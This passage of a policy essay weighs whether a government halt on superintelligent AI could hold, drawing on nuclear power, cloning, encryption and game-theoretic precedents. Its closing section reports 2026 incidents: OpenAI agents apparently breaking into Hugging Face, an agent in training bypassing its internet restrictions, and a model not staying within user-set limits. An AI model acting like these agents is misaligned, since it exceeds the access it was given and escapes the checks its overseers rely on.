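MIRI's proposed halt would begin with an agreement among governments that knew what they were giving up. A skeptic can therefore discount every case in which friction, rather than a deliberate decision, held a technology back. American reactors stalled because of lawsuits, revisions, interest rates and weak demand, which doesn't show that Congress could have chosen that result. If a president had proposed in 1968 that the country start building no reactors from 1978 to 2013, he would surely have lost.

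Friction nevertheless kept new American reactors from being started for 35 years. Heninger gives a figure of 45 years without new plants, but he notes in a footnote that this runs from the start of one plant to the completion of another, and the Vogtle reactors were under construction from 2013. An open decision can be overruled by the next government. Merkel's government extended the lives of German reactors only eight years after parliament had agreed to close them, then reversed itself within months. Liz Truss ended the English fracking moratorium with one announcement. Nobody could repeal the delays, lost suppliers and nervous lenders that held up American reactors in the same way.

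Friction does not always outlast a deliberate ban, though. Italy went without reactors for decades after its 1987 votes, and the FAA's rule has lasted for more than 50 years. Where restrictions lasted, few powerful people badly wanted the technology back for most of that time. Once AI companies wanted electricity, American politicians began removing the friction on nuclear power too.

Another reply to the skeptic is that a deliberate obstacle should work at least as well as an accidental one, and Grace gives penicillin as an example of a drug that stalled although nobody opposed it. Grace also suspects that people who worry about AI treat any pressure as unlimited, so that a finite disincentive seems worthless to them. This is a fair point against the claim that nothing can slow AI. It supports a slowdown better than a complete halt, because the strength of an obstacle matters only relative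 to the pressure against it.

Korzekwa points out another difference between nuclear power and AI. The danger from nuclear waste grows with the number of plants, so halving construction roughly halves that danger, but a single AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a restriction as successful as the one on American reactors would still be inadequate, because it left existing reactors running. The friction that slowed construction also built up over a decade or more, at a pace nobody controlled.

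A lasting halt to AI would probably need both an open decision by governments and friction. Governments would have to decide because friction may not arrive in time or stop the right projects. Friction could then make their decision harder to reverse, as it did in Germany, where owners made the nuclear exit hard to undo by dismantling the plants. Heninger expects something similar with AI, because during a long pause researchers and investors would leave for other industries and algorithms would improve much more slowly, but the chips would still work.

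### Restrictions that may have been mistakes

Korzekwa calls public support for the American nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken". He thinks Chernobyl was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, but that much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon also regret the restrictions on nuclear power but use them as a precedent for halting AI. The restrictions are fair evidence that governments can stop an industry.

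A halt depends on governments picking the right target as well as on their capacity to enforce it. If the advocates are correct about nuclear power, governments have a poor record of picking targets. Coal killed far more people per unit of electricity than reactors did, yet Germany closed its reactors first. Voters and officials seem to have responded more to how frightening an accident looked than to how many people each technology killed. If they treat AI the same way, they may respond to a vivid accident by restricting whatever caused it, while ignoring a training run that looks harmless. Korzekwa observes that it may be hard even to distinguish a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine.

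Not everyone accepts that the nuclear rules were a mistake. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, criticises the recent push to speed up reactor approvals for AI. It doubts that the risks to safety and of spreading nuclear weapons are justified if the electricity mainly serves AI companies. Korzekwa's impression that scientists reject the NRC's model of radiation risk is also open to dispute, since a review by the US National Academies endorsed the same basic model in 2006.

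A restriction that mistakenly deprived people of something valuable is good evidence that societies can give up a lot, but it also casts doubt on their judgement. The supersonic ban was probably sensible when the FAA adopted it, but that is because Americans lost little by it. The best precedent for a halt to AI would be a government correctly giving up something very valuable because of a danger. The closure of the Groningen gas field comes closest, but the earthquakes there had already damaged thousands of buildings, and nobody can point to similar damage from a superintelligence before someone builds one.

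Regulators' bias towards refusal partly helps advocates of halting AI, because an official who fears blame for disasters will stop more of the dangerous projects as well as some harmless ones. Korzekwa suggests considering something like medical ethics boards for AI safety. But Congress gave those boards the power to refuse studies after the Tuskegee syphilis study, so they are not an example of how to obtain such power before a scandal.

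### What the lists leave out

AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for examples in which somebody held back, according to its project page. This is a reasonable way to show that restraint is possible, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody is collecting the failures. Maas has about 160 candidate cases. If all of them are genuine, the success rate is 80% if societies have seriously tried to restrain a technology 200 times, but only 4% if they have tried 4,000 times.

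On the other hand, Maas's point about forgotten projects implies that the record of successful restraint is incomplete too, and nobody knows which omission is larger. He also remarks that people mistake restraint for technical failure, but a researcher looking for restraint may make the opposite mistake. For example, someone who overlooked Concorde's fuel consumption might attribute its failure to the sonic boom.

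A better list would start with technologies that faced organised opposition and record what happened to each. It would include the early work on recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genes from different species. Grace cites the moratorium that researchers organised in the 1970s as an example of restraint, but it delayed the research only briefly. They replaced it with safety guidelines in 1975 and built a large industry on the work. By 1982 a company was selling insulin made by modified bacteria.

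In the 1970s prominent doctors and ethicists called for a moratorium on in vitro fertilisation, and the US government in effect refused to fund research on it. A British team delivered the first baby in 1978, and more than ten million children have since been born this way. American clinics went ahead because many couples wanted a child enough to pay for the treatment themselves, and the clinics could keep the fees. Brazilian farmers who planted smuggled soy could likewise sell the harvest within months, and their government gave up its ban.

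## Whether restrictions would hold against the gains expected from superintelligence

Brazil's soy farmers and America's fertility clinics got past restrictions because they could collect the gains quickly and keep them. AI companies hope to do the same on a much larger scale. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work. In *The future of AI is already written*, published in October 2025, they argue that the prospect of such large gains makes nuclear power a poor guide to AI. They accept that people can delay a powerful technology but think people cannot choose to go without it.

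### The Mechanize argument

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They point out that inventors often reach the same idea independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each invented the electrical process still used to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

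This is good evidence that a ban on research in one country will not keep an idea from the world for long, but weaker evidence about whether governments can stop people from using the idea. Physicists in several countries realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, yet France went on to generate most of its electricity from reactors, while Italy generates none that way.

Their argument about restrictions rests on three premises:

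1. People can restrict a technology when a substitute works about as well and costs little more. Without new reactors, Americans could burn coal and gas.
2. When a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides, attempts to prevent it fail.
3. AI that can replace human workers would give such an advantage, because a machine could in principle do any task. A country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

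The record supports the point that the restricted technologies had substitutes. Germans burned coal, European farmers imported soy and travellers flew on ordinary jets. Coal was a good substitute only for the people who paid for the electricity. Its smoke killed thousands who had no say, but the people paying had more influence on the outcome. The claim that restrictions fail when a technology offers unique advantages needs separate evidence, and Barnett and colleagues offer several examples of failure and one apparent exception.

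### Bombs, smuggled machines and encryption

Barnett and colleagues consider the spread of nuclear weapons a better test of whether restrictions would hold than nuclear power, because nuclear weapons have no substitute. Heninger, in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, considers the record on nuclear weapons mixed. About ten countries have them, far fewer than could build them, and he counts only the United States and France as having developed them independently. Nobody has tested a more powerful bomb than the one the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and he thinks test bans are probably part of the reason.

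By the time of the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, five countries had already tested a bomb. Diplomacy then kept the number low, partly because Japan and West Germany could rely on American weapons instead of building their own. A halt to AI would be harder to achieve, because its advocates want to stop even the first builder. The treaty against biological weapons is not an encouraging precedent either, since the Soviet Union signed it and continued to develop such weapons in secret.

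Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting industrial machinery. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes how workers, machines and blueprints left anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, until Britain gave up the policy as futile. Samuel Slater, for example, learned the design of cotton-spinning machines as an apprentice, emigrated, and rebuilt them from memory in Rhode Island.

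But Britain wanted a monopoly on the machines, and its own mills used them as much as they could. Foreign governments were eager to get them too. The example is a fair warning about export controls, such as American limits on selling AI chips to China, but it doesn't show what would happen if the leading countries agreed not to use a machine themselves.

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials decrypt calls. Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years. The Clipper Chip did fail quickly, but the government did not relax most of the export rules until 2000. Barnett and colleagues also write that the government prosecuted developers, but it never charged the best-known target, Phil Zimmermann. Prosecutors investigated him for three years after his program PGP spread abroad,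 then dropped the case in 1996.

Encryption was unusually hard to contain because anyone could copy a program for free and run it at home. A finished AI model is just as easy to copy once somebody publishes or steals it. But training a more capable one still takes a data centre full of chips, which is why MIRI's treaty concentrates on hardware. Encryption also became more valuable every year as banks and shops moved online, and the people who wanted it did not expect it to hurt them.

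The remaining example is the printing press, which Catholic monarchs licensed and censored without stopping the growth of Protestantism. They wanted the books they approved of, so they never tried to do without printing. The Ottoman Empire came closer to doing without it, since nobody printed books in Turkish there until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether the cause was a ban or a lack of demand.

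### Human cloning

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. Scottish scientists produced a cloned sheep, Dolly, in 1996. Many governments then banned human cloning, and no one has credibly reported a cloned baby. Barnett and colleagues explain this by arguing that the benefits would come too slowly. A country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait for the clones to grow up, and would need many decades or even centuries to gain a meaningful lead. One generation of abstaining is therefore weak evidence about technologies with immediate benefits.

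This is plausible, and the dangers and doubtful appeal of human cloning are another reason to discount the case. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and scientists did not clone monkeys by the same basic method until 2018. Cloning a person would have meant many miscarriages, and perhaps children harmed by the procedure, to give a customer a copy of somebody. Grace and others who cite cloning as a great temptation resisted need to show who wanted it.

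In *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago objects to the way Barnett and colleagues handle such exceptions. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI that assists individual people, so he has a commercial interest on the other side. Drago notes that Barnett and colleagues begin by claiming that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, then narrow this to technologies with a decisive advantage. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because an advantage counts as decisive if countries build the technology and not if they all abstain.

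He is right that Barnett and colleagues offer no way to measure an advantage except by the outcome. The claim becomes testable if someone estimates the size and timing of the gain before the outcome is known. It would then be a statement about probabilities, which a few examples could neither prove nor refute.

### Competition as a filter

Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in 2015 that supports the Mechanize view better than a list of failures can. He was an academic political scientist then and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He restated the theory in a 2025 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Scholars who study inventors closely usually find people making choices, while scholars who study whole centuries find trends that hardly respond to anyone's wishes. Dafoe thinks both are right. In his account, a group can ignore a new technology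 until a rival uses it to become richer or stronger, and then the group has to adopt it or lose its resources to the rival.

The pressure works even without a war, because governments try to foresee what would make them lose one. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of learning from repeated crashes.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. In the 17th century its Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop, and he says Japan lost the technology for some 200 years. Some historians think he exaggerates, since farmers and local lords kept many old guns. But Japan certainly fell far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Within 15 years the Tokugawa government had fallen, and its successors set out to learn from Western industry.

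The sea protected Japan from military competition for two centuries. If a Chinese company is only about six months behind, as MIRI's researchers think, then on Dafoe's theory the United States has very little freedom to stop alone. An agreement among all the serious competitors could avoid this problem, because the competitive pressure he describes starts only when at least one of them adopts the technology. He also says that military competition has declined a good deal in modern times, though politicians still respond strongly to claims that an adversary is getting ahead.

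Dafoe also argued in his thesis that a way of life can beat its rivals and still fail because its environment cannot sustain it. A superintelligence that escaped control would be an extreme case, because the winner of the race to build it would not survive.

### How much larger the gain would be

Heninger estimates that cheap reactors would save $16 billion a year, which is about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity and 0.05% of a $30 trillion economy. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if the world's output in one year exceeds its previous peak by 30%. If the American economy grew that fast, it would add $9 trillion in the first year, over 500 times the saving from reactors.

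Part of the $9 trillion would have come anyway, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring the economy to about $37 trillion in ten years. The next table subtracts that growth.

| Yearly growth with AI | Extra output in the first year | Multiple of the $16 billion | Economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.3 trillion | 19 | $40 trillion |
| 10% | $2.4 trillion | 150 | $78 trillion |
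| 30% | $8.4 trillion | 525 | $414 trillion |

The comparison with $16 billion somewhat favors the critics, because that figure leaves out most of what Americans lost by burning coal. Adding climate damage and early deaths brings the yearly total to $246 billion, and $9 trillion is 37 times that. If AI added only one percentage point to growth, its first-year gain would be about the same as the yearly gain from replacing coal with reactors, which Americans went without for decades. AI's gain would be larger in later years, because the extra growth compounds and the saving on coal does not.

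The $16 billion is still the better measure of how hard people would push against a restriction, because customers and utilities could have seen that money, while hardly anyone noticed the rest. The trillions estimated for geoengineering overstate the temptation in the same way.

With AI, the gains may be divided the other way round. Companies expect to collect a great deal, while the public's share is uncertain. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years at roughly one in three. Barnett and colleagues answer that governments would redistribute the wealth. A restriction on AI would meet a far richer lobby than the restriction on reactors did, but it might have more public support if voters doubt that this redistribution would happen.

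### Whether such growth would come

Erdil and Besiroglu reason that an economy today can quickly build more machines but cannot build more workers. If AI could do the workers' jobs, investment would produce both, and the extra output would pay for still more of each. They show that growth could exceed 30% a year even without faster invention if an artificial worker costs no more than

*s*<sup>10/7</sup> × $150,000,

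where *s* is the share of output that a society saves and invests. To estimate the cost of a worker, they assume that software could match the human brain with 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. On the chips of 2023 that comes to about $15,000, so a society would have to save 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country. If the brain needs ten times as many operations, the worker costs $150,000 and the society would have to save everything it produces. They add that chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight.

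The model leaves out the price of robots. It also assumes that AI can do every job, so the researchers tried a version in which people still have to do some of them. If AI does 90% of tasks almost for free, and the tasks depend on one another about as much as labour and machinery do now, output could rise a hundredfold. This result assumes practically unlimited artificial labour, but they estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have simulated at most 100 million workers, fewer than the American labour force.

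Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were about even, and warned against high confidence in that figure. They thought land and energy might run short, or automation might spread over so many decades that growth never reached 30% in any one year. They also cited Tom Davidson, who had put the chance of explosive growth at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Two years later, they joined Barnett in calling full automation inevitable. The later essay sets no date, so the two claims are compatible, but it leaves out the earlier doubts.

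Regulation was among the objections Erdil and Besiroglu took most seriously in 2023. Training an advanced model needs a large, conspicuous amount of computing, which makes it easier to regulate than most software. Governments could restrict large training runs, bar AI from some kinds of work, or use copyright law to keep data from developers. Erdil and Besiroglu also thought that visible failures might frighten people into action.

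They still thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They cite estimates that better software was doubling the efficiency of training every 9 to 16 months, which over ten years would cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about 180 to 10,000. The human brain shows that a mind can run on very little energy, so a government enforcing a ban might eventually have to watch ever smaller groups of people. They expected rules on AI to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like the regulation of reactors.

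Their conclusion concerns growth over several decades, and MIRI's proposed halt could also last for decades. Heninger reports that Barnett himself once argued that a regulatory ratchet within existing institutions might pause AI for 50 years, though a pause of 1,000 years would need something more drastic. Critics who accept a delay of 50 years concede most of what advocates of a halt want. Yudkowsky and Soares think 80 years might well be enough.

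### A prize that kills the winner

All of this assumes that somebody survives to enjoy the gains, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider almost impossible in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Grace uses a simple game to show how much depends on that degree of certainty.

In her ordinary arms race, building weapons costs a player one unit, and a player who has more weapons than the other takes the other's ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposes that if either side builds, there is an even chance that both lose ten units to a catastrophe, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. These are one player's average results:

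| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

Each side's best choice is now to copy its rival, so if both hold back or both build, neither has a reason to change. In the ordinary arms race, each side had a reason to build when both held back.

The result depends on *p*, the chance that building leads to catastrophe. A player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p* units, so building is better than holding back if *p* is below 45%. If a rival is building, a player can expect −1 − 10*p* units by building too and −10 by holding back, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%. Above 90%, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

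Grace says that her numbers are made up, and the loss of everyone's lives should surely count for more than ten times the cost of building. If it counts for 100 units, building alone is worthwhile only when the danger is below about 8%. The 90% threshold stays the same however large the loss, because a player who holds back dies anyway if the rival's machine kills everyone. So a government that regards extinction as an almost infinite loss has a strong reason not to start a race, but the size of that loss gives it no reason to drop out of one that others will continue.

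In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might gamble on superintelligence if it expected a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction. In Grace's game, such a state would hold back on its own only if it valued survival at more than 17 times the prize. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is vastly higher than 5%, and that leaders who understood this would keep to a treaty out of fear for their children.

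For leaders who don't believe in the danger, they propose a coalition of major powers that would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives. It would monitor the world's computing and use military force as a last resort. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. In Grace's terms, the coalition adds a large penalty to building, which can deter even these leaders.

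### What officials know, and who makes the chips

Heninger doubts that the prospect of $9 trillion would influence governments as strongly as its size suggests. Ministers do not know that AI will bring such growth, only that people with a stake in it predict so, and most new technologies come with similar promises. In 1973, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply 56% of American electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20%. The saving from reactors looks small in hindsight, but officials in the early 1970s had been told that nuclear power was the power source of the future.

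Heninger's argument was stronger when he made it in 2023 than it is now. Four technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, about 45 times his estimate for nuclear power. Investors can be wrong about the future, but a senator can see the money a new data centre brings to their state without relying on forecasts.

Heninger's other point has held up better. At several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so a small number of governments could control it. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips that use them. A state that wanted to break a halt would have to rebuild much of this supply chain itself or collect existing chips, whereas Slater brought British textile technology to America by memorizing the designs and emigrating.

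Heninger admits that researchers can work on AI remotely and send a finished system anywhere. He thinks preventing a discovery is easier than preventing its spread, because a country that copies a technology already knows it works. This favours stopping early and supports the limits on research in MIRI's draft treaty.

### Other kinds of AI as a substitute

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the world could give up the most dangerous AI without losing most of the benefit, and Drago argues this in a different way. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would allow existing chatbots, and also medical AI as long as it is supervised and does not become dangerously general. If specialised systems could find new medicines and materials, they would partly substitute for superintelligence, contrary to the Mechanize argument's claim that the decisive kind of AI has no substitute.

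Drago wants companies to develop AI that helps people do their work instead of replacing them, along with powerful tools for narrow purposes, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He does not ask for a halt. His precedent is renewable energy, where governments and investors paid for solar panels and wind turbines long before they were competitive, and the technology became cheaper as factories produced more of it. He writes that renewables now supply close to half of all electricity. The share is closer to a third, but his point still holds.

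Barnett and colleagues reply that tools for workers will eventually lose to full automation. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They accept that AI that assists people is more useful for now. Drago answers that this head start would bring makers of assistive tools more customers and so let them improve faster, though he admits he cannot guarantee it.

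Renewables are also a less helpful precedent than they seem, because solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, whereas a company that employs no people and a company whose people have good tools do not sell identical goods at similar prices. Dafoe considers steering technology an important idea but describes it as difficult, because someone has to see two workable paths before the market has chosen one, then predict where each leads. Narrow AI might still make a halt easier to accept, even if it never matched superintelligence. People tolerated restrictions on nuclear reactors when the substitute was coal, which was worse in most respects except price.

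### Disagreement and defection

The argument that nobody wants a deadly prize persuades only people who believe the prize is deadly, and people disagree enormously about that. Grace reports a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil want to speed up automation. In Grace's game, someone who puts the danger at 5% will race unless they care far more about surviving than about winning, and they may sincerely think that a more reckless rival would run a greater risk.

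The harm from a violation also differs between a reactor ban and an AI halt. Suppose ten groups could build a dangerous AI system, and each has a 5% chance of breaking a halt over some period. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 40%. A reactor ban with the same compliance would prevent about 95% of construction. Its supporters would call that a success, because a few extra reactors would add only a little to the risk of an accident. If the advocates of a halt are right about superintelligence, though, a few extra projects could undo the halt.

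By their own premise, therefore, the halt would have to hold better than past restrictions did. Most of those bans had gaps. Spanish farmers grew modified maize, Concorde flew over the oceans, and England lifted its fracking ban for five weeks. But few of those restrictions had an enforcer. The halt would have inspectors, control of the chip supply and possibly air forces behind it, and a government would have better reasons to punish a violation than the FAA had to punish a sonic boom.

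The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic about some groups and too optimistic about others. A company that sees its rivals comply has less reason to cheat, because it isn't holding back alone. But a single discovered violation might lead all the others to cheat, as in the game with two stable outcomes.

### Companies and governments in 2026

Until 2026 nobody had seen how AI companies behave when caution costs them money. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of such training on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment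 and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

A second pause went further. On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, in October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits that its users set (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

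These pauses are evidence against the view that nobody can hold AI back. A company stopped work on one of the most valuable products in the world, though no law required it to. But the pauses were much weaker than a halt. OpenAI chose when to stop and what would count as safe enough, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after restarting its big training run. An agent that ignores instructions is also a bad product and a legal danger to its maker. Grace's argument about technologies that harm their makers predicts restraint in this situation, where the harm has already happened and everyone can see who was at fault. It gives less reason to expect restraint with a system that behaves well in every test.

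On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down alone, as Dafoe's theory would lead one to expect. A company can accept evaluators and keep most of its lead, but it would lose much of that lead by slowing down unless its rivals slowed too.

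Coordination on pace would need a government, at least to punish a company that broke the agreement, and the American president was unwilling. On 26 September, after OpenAI had disclosed its second pause, Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His reason was the one expected from the Mechanize argument, a fear of holding back a valuable industry, but his administration was also loosening the rules on reactors and supersonic flight, whose gains are far smaller.

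After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States nevertheless announced on 25 September that it and China, its main competitor, would open a channel for AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither government offered to limit its own development. In Grace's game, players who can talk are more likely to both hold back, but only if each believes that the other will, and a president who rules out slowing down gives China little reason to believe it.

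Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union also began with a line of communication. The two countries set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles in 1972. The Soviet stockpile of warheads roughly tripled in those nine years.
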